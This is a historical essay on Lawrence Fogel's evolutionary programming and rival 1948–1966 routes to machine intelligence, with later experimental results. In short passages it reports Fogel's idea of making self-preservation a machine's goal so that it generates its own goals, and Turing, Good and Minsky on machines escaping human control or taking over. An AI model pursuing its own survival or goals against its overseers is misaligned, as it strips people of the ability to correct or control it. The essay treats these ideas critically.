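# Lawrence J. Fogel's proposal to evolve machine intelligence, and its place among early views of how AI would arrive

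## How machine intelligence was expected to arrive, 1948–1966

Lawrence J. Fogel (1928–2007) was an American aerospace engineer who argued in the 1960s that people could evolve machine intelligence by mutation and selection instead of designing it. He and his colleagues Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh made this case in the book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966).

Fogel wanted to copy evolution, which occurs wherever living things differ from one another, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Biologists call these conditions variation, inheritance and selection. New variation comes from mutations, changes in the hereditary material that arise regardless of whether they help their carrier. Selection then acts on these mutations slowly. Suppose that one animal in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 10 percent more surviving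 offspring. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the carriers need 73 generations to become a majority, provided chance does not wipe them out while they are few.

In Fogel's method, evolutionary programming, the computer mutated candidate machines, scored them on a task, and kept the best. The experimenter had to write the scoring rule because evolution on a computer, unlike evolution in nature, needs someone to choose the standard by which variants succeed. Other people who thought about machine intelligence in those years considered other routes, and they disagreed with Fogel and each other about what would make the machine better and who would decide what counted as better.

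### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed the theory of universal computing machines in the 1930s, wrote about an evolutionary route to machine intelligence eighteen years before Fogel's book. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He included a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. The report was not published until after his death in 1954, so it could have guided few of the people who first tried such a search on a computer.

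Turing returned to the idea in 1950, this time in a published paper. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is best known for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Its last part discusses how to build a machine that would do well at the game. Turing guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write that much if they discarded nothing, and he thought a faster method was desirable.

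His faster method was to program the mind of a child and educate it. He held that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the mind at birth was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so a programmer could imitate it without much trouble. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's.

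Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the results. Turing likened this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponded to the hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

Turing expected the experimenter to work faster than nature. Survival of the fittest, he wrote, is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent judge should not need anything like 73 generations to see that one machine learns better than another. Nor does the experimenter have to wait for a lucky accident, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that would cure it. This argument depends on being able to trace the cause, but a few pages later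 Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. The less the experimenter understands the machine, the more his improvements become guesses, and the closer the procedure comes to slow natural evolution. Turing did see some use for guessing. He recommended a random element in learning machines because, where many solutions would be satisfactory, trying them at random is probably better than going through them in order, and he pointed out that evolution does the same.

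Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" already contains much of Fogel's proposal. To explain digital computers, Turing describes a wheel that clicks through three positions under the control of a lever. The wheel is a small finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states, whose current state and input determine its output and next state. Fogel proposed to evolve machines of this kind. But Turing expected an experimenter to examine each child machine and think up the next change, while Fogel's experimenter would write a scoring rule and let random mutation make the changes. Turing also wanted evolution only to find a promising child machine, which would then reach adult intelligence through teaching. He had tried teaching one such machine, but he thought his methods too unorthodox to count the experiment a success, and he reported no attempt to evolve one.

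In this scheme, the machine's goals come from its teacher. Turing proposed reward signals, which make the preceding behavior more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which make it less likely. He saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. This limit applies to any method that trains by score alone. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, free of reward and punishment, through which the teacher could give orders in some symbolic language.

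Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He wrote little about danger in the 1950 paper but said more in a talk the following year. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about catastrophe from AI, quotes Turing as expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

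### Heuristic programming

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell planned to find out how adults solve problems and write that down as a program, rather than start with a childlike machine. Simon explained the plan in a 1957 talk, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's work is different. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, means finding words to meet a vague aim, with no algorithm to follow. People manage such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search without guaranteeing a result, and Simon held that a computer could use them too. He admitted that there were still very few working examples. The one he knew best was a program that he, Newell and the programmer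 J. C. Shaw had written to discover proofs of mathematical theorems.

The same three men built a more ambitious program in 1957, the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). It used what they called means–ends analysis. The program compared a description of the present state with a description of the goal and picked out a difference between them. It then looked for an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If the operation could not yet run, making it possible became a new, smaller goal, and the program repeated the procedure for that goal.

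Newell and Simon give the example of a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce. His car won't start, so his next goal is a working car, and for that he needs a battery. Repair shops have batteries, but the shop doesn't know he needs one. This is a difference in information, which he can remove by telephone, and picking up the telephone is something he can do immediately.

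A programmer improves the system by giving it better heuristics, many of them taken from watching people work, and the process involves no randomness or breeding. Simon also said that computers could learn to improve in a limited area. The user sets the goal in symbols, and the program records every smaller goal it derives, so people can check them. This made the machine's goals easier to see than on any other route. However, somebody had to describe the problem in the right terms beforehand, including which operations reduce which differences, and for a sick-leave policy that is most of the difficulty.

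Simon made the boldest forecasts of the period. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. By then, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He also expected machines to handle, in the "visible future", the whole range of problems that the human mind had tackled. According to Conversable Economist, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a chess match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

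### Cybernetics and machines that reproduce

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took its name from a 1948 book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. In a modest sense, the thermostat pursues a goal, which is the temperature somebody has set.

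Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) describes an organized system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle. The system learns if it adjusts that principle to do better by a "criterion of merit". His example was the checkers program of Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, which improved with experience. Wiener explained that such a program can give each legal move a figure of merit, based on things experienced players value, such as keeping one's pieces, staying mobile and commanding many squares, and then play the move with the highest figure. One way for the program to learn is to adjust how it calculates that figure.

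Wiener thought that species learn, as individuals do, and called natural selection a kind of "racial learning". The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because his definition of learning requires a criterion of merit. In checkers the rules supply one, but a species has none except leaving descendants. To produce a useful machine by natural selection, someone would have to tie reproduction to usefulness.

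According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann wanted very complex automata for hard scientific and engineering problems and saw reproduction and evolution as a means of getting them. By 1948 he had a design on paper. One unit builds whatever machine a tape describes, another copies the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. Given a tape that describes the whole apparatus, the apparatus builds a duplicate and puts a copy of the tape into it. The apparatus uses the tape twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy without interpreting. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. A random change to the tape passes to the offspring, so the machines can evolve, and von Neumann showed that offspring could be more complex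 than their parents. Muehlhauser quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann said that above a certain critical size this process could become "explosive".

Von Neumann gave no date for any of this, and the machinery was far beyond the computers of his day. When he died in 1957, he had a detailed design for only the simplest version, a grid of square cells on which one machine and its tape took up about 200,000 cells. A working implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. The design also included nothing to make useful machines leave more offspring than useless ones. Von Neumann remarked that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without saying what surroundings it operates in, but he did not choose surroundings that would reward the right abilities.

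Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, ran evolution experiments on a computer in 1953, working night shifts at von Neumann's institute in Princeton. He filled a row of memory locations with small integers that copied themselves elsewhere under fixed rules. Clusters of cooperating numbers formed, reproduced, mutated and picked up parasites. At first he set them no task. In 1959 and 1960 he made clusters that competed for the same location play a simple game, and the winner took the location. In several runs the level of play rose, though not consistently. In one run a parasite stopped its hosts from improving. These game-playing experiments are the closest to Fogel's work in the decade before it.

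Wiener worried about the criterion of merit itself. The last part of *God and Golem* discusses the relations between people and machines, where he expected his generation to fall into "moral traps". He connected these traps with old legends in which a charm grants a wish to the letter and ruins the person who made it. A machine likewise pursues the purpose it was given, whether or not that was what the person meant. The warning applies to any approach, including Fogel's, in which a person writes down a standard and a mechanism works to meet it. Wiener also raised the question of rivalry, since someone who builds a game-playing machine is a creator on a small scale and may well lose to the machine if it learns.

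### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more interested in what the first intelligent machine would build than in the machine itself. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

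Good set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he finished in 1964 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and considered it beyond question. The first step follows from his definition, but the explosion also requires that each gain in intelligence leave the next one no harder to achieve, and he offered no evidence for this.

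The educator and computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. I. J. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a poor bargain, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

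Good's machine was to be a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units modeled loosely on nerve cells, with huge numbers of them active at once. People would choose its design by trial, theory and experiment, then teach it much as one teaches a child, partly by positive and negative reinforcement, a plan close to Turing's. Good borrowed the word "mutation" from evolution to describe how the strength of each connection would change in small steps. An unused connection would have a slight chance of mutation downwards, while one that had contributed to a unit's activity would have a slight chance of mutation upwards. However, these mutations happen inside a single machine and use determines their direction, so this is a theory of learning and involves no breeding.

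Good thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. He wanted it built early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because it relies on the machine's cooperation to secure that same cooperation. In 1959 he had put the requirement differently, and perhaps better, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how to do this in either paper, and his design's only means of instilling an aim was reinforcement from an instructor.

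Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, had objected in 1961 to blind search as a way to intelligence, but in September 1966, the year of Fogel's book, he too predicted that machines would evolve. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving, and some ability to recognize an improvement, before it can improve itself substantially. Programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once that changed, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin, and he left open whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Minsky was describing deliberate redesigns by a program with a model of its own workings, whereas Fogel's form of evolution required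 only a score.

| Route | What was to be built | What would improve it | Who would set its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child machine | A simple program able to learn | The experimenter's changes, then teaching | The teacher |
| Heuristic programming | A program that searches symbolic options by rules of thumb | Better rules, many of them from the study of human problem solving | The user, who states the goal outright |
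| Cybernetics | Machines that learn by feedback, and automata that reproduce | Adjustment toward a criterion of merit; for the automata, heritable mutation | Whoever picks the criterion; for the automata, no one |
| Ultraintelligent machine | A very large artificial neural network | Reinforcement, then redesign by the machine itself | Its instructors, for as long as it stays docile |
| Evolutionary programming | Finite-state machines | Random mutation, with the best scorers kept | The experimenter, through the scoring rule |

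## How Fogel evolved predicting machines, and what he expected of them, 1960–1967

Fogel trained as an electrical engineer and spent the 1950s working on instruments for aircraft and helicopters. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*, he devised a mathematical model of the pilot as one part of an aircraft's control system and included anticipation among its qualities. At Convair, a division of the aerospace company General Dynamics in San Diego, he began researching displays that let a pilot "fly ahead" of the aircraft.

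In 1960 and 1961 Fogel was on leave at the US National Science Foundation, where his job was to project what the country would need as science advanced. The biography *Lawrence J. Fogel*, on the engineering-history site ETHW, dates evolutionary programming to 1960. Fogel began a research program on it when he returned to General Dynamics in 1961, and it was the subject of his 1964 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles. The dissertation became the basis of his 1966 book with Owens and Walsh. By then the three men had founded a company, Decision Science, to apply the method to practical problems.

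### Why prediction, and why evolution

According to *Evolutionary Programming*, a set of lecture slides on the book, Fogel and his co-authors defined intelligent behavior as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a suitable response in light of some objective. Prediction comes first because the choice of response depends on it. For example, a pilot who can't tell where the aircraft will be in ten seconds has no basis for choosing how to move the controls. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, had already called prediction a prerequisite for purposeful behavior.

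Fogel defined intelligence more broadly in "Inanimate Intellect Through Evolution", which the Office of Naval Research published in November 1967. He treated it as a measure of how well something succeeds at many different goals in many different environments. He also suggested a stricter test: a machine would count as intelligent only if it solved problems that had defeated people, and did so by discovering new techniques rather than through sheer speed. None of these definitions specifies what the objective should be.

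In *Adaption of Evolutionary Programming to the Prediction of Solar Flares*, a report for NASA, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1966) contrasted their method with heuristic programming and with the "bionic" approach, which copied human biology. Both of these approaches tried to replicate human performance, which the three men thought unnecessary. Evolution had already produced ways of coping with a wide variety of problems, as the survival of living things showed. They also saw no reason to assume that human beings were the most intelligent creatures possible.

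Evolution took billions of years, so Fogel relied on the digital computer to speed it up. He wrote in 1967 that tens of thousands of generations could pass in minutes. The experiments for NASA were much smaller, allowing no more than ten generations or 40 offspring before each prediction. In those experiments, an offspring counted as a generation if it scored at least as well as the best machine so far.

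### How the procedure worked

A finite-state machine can be written as a table that lists the output and next state for every combination of state and input, and marks the starting state. Fogel's example was a man with three states: asleep, awake and panicking. Most stimuli get no response while he sleeps, but a few wake him, and he probably says something when they do. The same stimulus can have a different effect once he is awake, and he can go straight from panic to sleep by fainting.

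Even a small machine, with five states and only 0 and 1 as inputs and outputs, has ten billion possible tables, not counting the choice of starting state. Each table has an entry for each of the ten combinations of state and input, and there are ten possibilities for each entry (two outputs times five next states). Many of the tables behave identically, but a computer of the 1960s still could not try them all.

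In Fogel's experiments, the environment was a sequence of symbols. A machine read the symbols one at a time, and the program treated each output as a guess about the next symbol. In the Office of Naval Research article, Fogel ran a three-state machine on the sequence 1011100, and it produced 0010111. Two of the first six outputs matched the next symbol in the sequence, for a score of 33 percent. The seventh output predicted a symbol that had not yet appeared.

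The program then made an offspring by mutating the machine at random. A mutation could add or delete a state, or change a transition between states, an output, or the starting state. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel report in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that each kind of mutation was equally likely in the original work. The program scored the offspring on the same history as its parent and in the same way. In the simplest version, the better of the two became the next parent. More often, the program kept the best few machines, partly in case the environment changed.

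After a set amount of evolution, the best machine predicted the next, still unseen symbol. When the true symbol arrived, the program added it to the history and resumed evolution from the surviving machines. David Fogel's 1994 survey, reprinted in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*, describes this process as a series of separate optimization problems, because each new symbol slightly changes which machine is best.

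The experimenter defined "best" by choosing a payoff function, which could penalize every error equally or penalize larger errors more. Fogel thought equal penalties were often more realistic, since a missile that gets only one shot gains nothing from a near miss. The experimenter could also make some symbols worth more than others, or subtract a small amount from a machine's score for each state it had. Without that last penalty, a machine could grow until it held a copy of the sequence it had read.

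The repeating string 101110011101, which Fogel and his colleagues used in their early experiments, shows how these parts work together. The three machines below are illustrations and do not come from his runs. Each machine's score is the fraction of symbols it predicts correctly over a full cycle of twelve, minus 0.01 for each of its states.

| Rule the machine follows | States | Correct out of 12 | Score after the penalty |
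|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.657 |
| Predict 0 after two or more 1s in a row, otherwise 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.730 |
| Predict 0 after three 1s in a row, otherwise 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.803 |

The two-state machine needs one state for "the last symbol was 0" and another for "the last symbol was 1". If it reads a 1 in the second state, it has read at least two 1s in a row and predicts 0. The three-state machine waits for one more 1 before predicting 0, and the gain from its extra correct prediction far exceeds its additional penalty of one hundredth.

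Evolving the two-state machine into the three-state one is harder than one would guess from their scores, because it takes a new state, a transition that leads to it, and a changed output. Adding the state alone, or the state and its transition, doesn't improve accuracy and incurs a 0.01 penalty. A program that made one mutation at a time and kept only the best machine would therefore discard these intermediate machines. The NASA program could avoid this because it made one, two or three mutations per offspring with equal probability, could retain several machines, and after each mutation automatically set every output to the symbol that had worked best so far.

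### Experiments on artificial sequences

The first four experiments in the book used this repeating string, which Fogel and Fogel returned to twenty years later in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (1986). The researchers started with copies of one five-state machine, kept the best three machines in each round, and varied how often each kind of mutation occurred. According to the slides in *Evolutionary Programming*, one run produced perfect predictors after the 19th symbol, and even the worst run predicted well once the string had repeated a few times. The machines ended with eight to ten states. The slides are a secondary source and not always consistent. There is also a longer version, titled *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* like the book. According to both, the program made a prediction after every five rounds, but the longer version also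 gives three generations per prediction.

A penalty of 0.01 per state kept the machines much smaller and clearly affected their predictions only at the beginning. Performance improved when the researchers raised the chance of adding a state to 30 percent and cut the chance of deleting one to 10 percent. It also improved when they made two or three mutations per offspring.

In another experiment they reversed all the symbols in the environment at symbol 120. The number of states in the machines rose sharply, because the payoff function still counted the old symbols and a machine now had to account for both patterns. Scoring only recent symbols would have avoided this, but in a stable environment a longer history helped the machines learn faster. The right length of history to score therefore depended on whether the environment would change, which the experimenter might not know.

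For NASA, the team tested how well the method handled noise. The underlying signal repeated the eight symbols 13576420. Each symbol occurs only once in the cycle, so the current one always determines the next, and the program found a one-state machine that predicted the signal perfectly within 18 offspring. The team then raised or lowered some of the symbols by one. With 82.5 percent of the symbols unchanged, the machines got 59.3 percent of their first 81 predictions right and made only six errors in the last 30. With 56.2 percent unchanged, they got 22.2 percent right.

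In the last entry for this series in Fogel's 1967 article, every symbol was disturbed, yet the score rose to 70.4 percent. This can't be ordinary accuracy, because each symbol had moved up or down with equal probability, so nobody could expect to guess more than half of them. The explanation is in the NASA report, where Fogel and colleagues treated the two possible values at each point as a new signal and counted how often the machines identified it. Finding the limits within which the noise moved was an achievement, but this score is not comparable with the others.

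One baseline in the same article also overstates the method's advantage. The team made a sequence by sorting the powers of 2 and 3 by size and taking the remainder of each after division by 7. The machines predicted 56.6 percent of the first 216 symbols correctly, and 78 percent of the last 50. Fogel compared this with 8.5 percent for always choosing the most frequent symbol so far. But only six remainders can occur, so random guessing among them would have scored about 17 percent, which is still far below the machines' score.

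In a cleaner test, described in the 1965 paper, Fogel and colleagues fed random 0s and 1s into a hidden machine that produced four different symbols, and had the program predict its output. After 160 predictions, the program had 51.5 percent right. It could use relevant information, reaching 80 percent when it was also given the hidden machine's input. But it was poor at ignoring irrelevant information, and its score dropped to 40.5 percent when the researchers gave it an unrelated sequence of 0s and 1s instead.

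The most ambitious artificial sequence marked each whole number with a 1 if it was prime and a 0 if it was not. No finite-state machine can predict this sequence perfectly forever, because the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. If a machine's predictions were always right, one could feed them back as its input, and a machine with a fixed number of states that runs on its own output must eventually repeat itself.

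With a penalty of 0.01 per state, five surviving machines and ten rounds of evolution before each prediction, the program came to predict the primes quite well with very few states, because primes become rarer. Only 46 of the first 200 whole numbers are prime, so a machine that always predicts "not prime" is right 77 percent of the time and needs just one state. The researchers then changed the payoff function so that it no longer favored this strategy. A correct 1 now earned as many points as there had been 0s before it, and a correct 0 as many as there had been 1s. According to *Evolutionary Programming*, the machines then quickly learned that multiples of 2 and 3 are not prime, and showed some sign of learning the same about multiples of 5.

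The slides also mention a contest in which the evolutionary program consistently beat human subjects, who saw ten symbols and guessed the next one. Without the scores or the number of subjects, it is hard to judge how large the advantage was, and the contest didn't test other kinds of tasks.

A test of pattern recognition failed. The researchers drew sixteen signals in four groups of four, with similar peaks and valleys within each group. They evolved a machine to predict each signal and then tried it on the other fifteen. They hoped each machine would predict the other members of its group better than the rest, as it would if it had picked up the resemblances a person would see. Each machine predicted its own signal very well, but none sorted the others this way. Fogel replied that nothing required a program to judge similarity as people do, and that this demand had held back artificial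 intelligence. His reply is consistent with his reasons for copying evolution. But the researchers had wanted the human grouping, and their payoff function had rewarded only predicting the next symbol.

### Solar flares, control and games

Fogel's team had cited its success with primes as grounds for trying the method on real measurements, and NASA paid the team to predict solar flares. In the first results, the program predicted the size class of 57.7 percent of 300 flares correctly, against 56.1 percent for the best conventional statistical method. It used a one-state machine that mostly predicted small flares, the most common kind. Fogel and colleagues did not consider the result significant, because it showed no particular ability to predict large flares. They rewrote the payoff function to make large flares count for more, and the machines began to predict them more often but also produced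 false alarms.

The evolved machines did worse at predicting daily sunspot numbers, which the team had divided into eight classes. They got 35.5 percent of their first 110 predictions right, while a simple program that based its predictions on which class had most often followed the current one reached about 40 percent after 150 predictions. The team suspected that its coding of the data was unsuitable or its sample too short, and it may have been right. Still, the method's best results came from sequences the researchers had constructed themselves.

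Fogel defined intelligence as prediction combined with a suitable response, and he tested the response on problems of control. The program first evolved a model of an unknown device from its inputs and outputs, then searched the model for the input that should produce the desired output. In one experiment with a five-state device, 20 of the first 50 control decisions were correct, twice the rate Fogel calculated for using the desired outputs themselves as inputs. He also returned to his old subject and evolved a machine to imitate a human operator in flight control. The human operator was harder to model than an artificial controller, mainly because his behavior varied.

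An opponent in a game can be modeled in the same way. Fogel reported that in simulated pursuits, a player who consulted the evolutionary program gained a significant advantage. When two such programs played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player may gain by betraying the other, both evolved machines that matched an equilibrium of the game. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. According to the NASA report, however, an intelligent opponent who discovered how the program searched could design a strategy against it.

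### Science, self-models and goals

Fogel believed that scientists already worked by evolution. They propose models of the world, test them against observations, keep those that succeed, and vary or combine them to get new ones. On this view, a program that evolves models mechanizes the scientific method. *Evolutionary Programming* therefore concluded that induction, the step from observations to general rules, had become a routine procedure. In his Office of Naval Research article, Fogel hoped that such programs would find new techniques for long-unsolved problems.

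The comparison leaves out much of what scientists do, such as deciding what to measure and what would count as a good explanation. In each of Fogel's experiments, researchers still made those decisions by choosing the symbols, the history and the payoff function beforehand. Their choices may have caused the trouble with the sunspots.

Thinking about games led Fogel to the idea of machines that model themselves. A player's move changes what both players can do next, so it helps to predict one's own behavior as well as the opponent's. Fogel doubted that a machine could know itself completely, and quoted the saying that "the cat can never taste its own tongue". But he thought consciousness required the ability to compare several models of oneself and use the best one, and he considered this ability worth experimenting on.

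The book went further, according to the slides. If the experimenters made self-preservation the goal, the machines might begin to show self-awareness, meaning they could describe the essential features of their own survival when asked. Only a creature that can model itself can change its sub-goals to support its survival, and the changes help only if the model is accurate. Fogel wrote in 1967 that once evolutionary programs could model both the environment and themselves, people could seriously consider machines with self-awareness and, ultimately, "an ability to generate their own goals".

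Fogel described no experiment of this kind in the article. The machines in his programs "survived" only by scoring well under a rule somebody else had written, and a machine that predicted flares did nothing to preserve itself. To make self-preservation a real goal, an experimenter would have had to give the machines something to lose and a way to protect it. Fogel did not explain how to do this, or what would happen to the experimenter's objective once a machine was choosing its own.

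Fogel also did not say when any of this would happen. Simon had given his forecasts a deadline of ten years and Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine within the century, but Fogel predicted in his article only "a profound effect upon mankind in the years to come". He looked forward to giving machines more responsibility for decisions, starting with the routine ones.

In the article, Fogel briefly warned that the automation of intellect could pose "a significant threat to society". People might lose the challenges that keep human intellect in good condition, and societies might preserve their structure even though their members' goals had changed. He did not mention the possibility that the machines themselves might take control or destroy the human race, which had worried Turing and Good.

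## Whether intelligence could be evolved: criticism and results since 1967

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), five years before Fogel's book, Minsky explained why he did not expect trial and error to produce intelligence. If a problem has a clear test for a right answer, a computer can in principle solve it by trying every possibility. But a full search of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ moves, and of chess about 10¹²⁰. Minsky remarked that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time. Faster hardware would not be enough, so something has to guide the search.

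Fogel's program was guided, because it kept the machines that scored better. Minsky called such methods "hill-climbing", in which a program makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats. He argued that hill-climbing requires both a way to tell which of two attempts is better and some reason to expect good attempts to lie near other good ones. In difficult problems, he thought, a small change usually makes either no difference or an enormous one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Where small changes don't affect the score, the search wanders with no information about which direction is better.

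Minsky's example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made those instructions more likely to appear again. It learned a few trivial tasks, but took about 1,000 times longer than chance would have. Later changes improved it to slightly worse than chance, but Minsky suspected that they had helped only by making the search more random. He blamed the small steps and the way the program gave credit to single instructions, which are useful only in groups. Fogel's program avoided the credit problem by scoring whole machines, but its small steps could still be a problem because some improvements needed several mutations at once.

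Minsky preferred to divide a problem into parts. A search of twenty steps with ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ possible paths, but four well-placed intermediate goals reduce the work to about 50,000 trials. He also wanted learning machines to practice on gradually harder problems. The only alternatives he saw were to build in advanced abilities from the start or to rely on "fantastic exploratory processes" like those of organic evolution.

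Some early readers of Fogel's book were more hopeful. Warren Brodey and Lindgren wrote in *Human Enhancement* in the late 1960s that the method was potentially "an extremely powerful tool", though it had dealt only with relatively simple problems.

### When selection helps

Selection keeps partial successes, which answers part of Minsky's objection. *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* uses the example of a string of 100 binary digits whose score is the number of 1s it contains. Someone who drew whole strings at random would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find the string of all 1s. A program could instead start with a string that is half 1s, flip one randomly chosen digit at a time, and undo any flip that lowers the score. It would reach the string of all 1s after about 450 flips on average.

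The program succeeds because each correct digit raises the score on its own. If the perfect string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, the program would have no partial successes to save, and the search would again take about 10³⁰ attempts. David Fogel, Lawrence Fogel's son, therefore wrote in his 1994 survey that the size of a space does not by itself determine how efficiently evolution can search it. A small space can be harder to search than a very large one.

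In the mid-1990s, Fogel and colleagues wrote that success requires offspring to behave much like their parents while still offering a nearly continuous range of new behavior, which is close to what Minsky had demanded. They acknowledged that this is harder to achieve with finite-state machines than with numbers. A number can change by a thousandth, but a machine's transition leads either to the same state as before or to a different one.

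### The 1986 tests

Lawrence and David Fogel had tested the method again in 1986, in a study for the US Army. After thirty runs had failed to produce a perfect predictor of the repeating twelve-symbol string from the 1966 book, they switched to the rates of adding and deleting states that had helped in the 1960s, and five of the next ten runs succeeded. If the new rates had made no difference, all five successes would have fallen among the last ten runs only about once in 2,600 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But people had chosen the better rates, and the task was easy by other means. A short program that looked for the smallest repeating pattern would have predicted this string perfectly after two cycles, or 24 symbols.

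They also tried keeping offspring that merely equaled their parents. This lets a program drift across one of Minsky's mesas instead of staying in one place until a mutation happens to improve it. In nine runs with a penalty of 0.01 per state, the average results were slightly better than before, and one run found a perfect eight-state predictor by the 63rd prediction. In other experiments, the machines grew quickly when the program kept equal offspring, and large machines were slow to adjust to a new environment.

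The evolved machines had more trouble when the researchers added noise by changing each symbol of the string with a probability of one in six. Even a machine that had learned the underlying pattern would then be right only 83 percent of the time. The best of ten runs reached about 65 percent, and the worst was no better than a coin toss after 196 predictions. The best result is unimpressive, because two-thirds of the symbols in the original string are 1s, and a machine that always predicted 1 would have been right about 61 percent of the time in the noisy string. The evolved machines grew to the limit of 25 states and fitted the noise as well as the signal.

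The Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, was a test with a much larger search space. Fogel and Fogel used only the last digit of each number, which gives a sequence that repeats every 60 symbols. A machine with ten states can predict it perfectly, but there are 10²⁰⁰ possible tables for a machine of that size. After 3,020 predictions, the program had been right 42 percent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 10 percent, so selection had clearly found some of the pattern, but a person who noticed the rule would have made no further mistakes.

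### An evolved checkers player

Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, blamed weak computers and flaws in the early methods for the field's obscurity over almost three decades. In the 1980s better computers let researchers apply simulated evolution to difficult practical problems, and publications multiplied. By then the aim had changed. Fogel had proposed evolutionary programming as a way to create artificial intelligence, but Bäck and colleagues discussed it mainly as a method of optimization, or finding the settings of a system that score best. Researchers now often evolved lists of numbers instead of finite-state machines.

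*Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 2001) describes how an artificial neural network with 5,046 adjustable numbers was evolved to play checkers. A conventional search program looked a few moves ahead, and the network rated the positions it found. In each generation, fifteen networks each produced one offspring, a copy with small random changes to its numbers. All thirty then played one another, gaining one point for a win and losing two for a defeat, and the fifteen with the most points became the next parents.

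The score was deliberately crude. Allen Newell had doubted that the result of a whole game held enough information for a machine to learn from in the time available, and Minsky had quoted him with approval. A network in this experiment received even less information, since its score was a total over several games.

After 840 generations, which took six months, the researchers played the best network's moves against people on a gaming website. Over 165 games it earned an average rating of 2045.85, which is expert level and better than 99.61 percent of the site's rated players. It also played a program that only counted pieces. When both looked equally far ahead, the network won ten of the eleven games that had a winner. When both had two minutes per move, which let the simpler program look further ahead, the network won eight and lost two. This last result suggests the network still had an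 advantage, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

Chellapilla and Fogel compared the network's task to that of a player who never learns the object of the game, but the task was easier than that. They had fixed the value of every won position at the maximum and every lost position at the minimum, and had supplied the look-ahead search and a network layout suited to the board. The network could not compete with human masters or with Chinook, the best checkers program of the time, which was rated 2814 and relied heavily on human expertise and a database of solved endgames.

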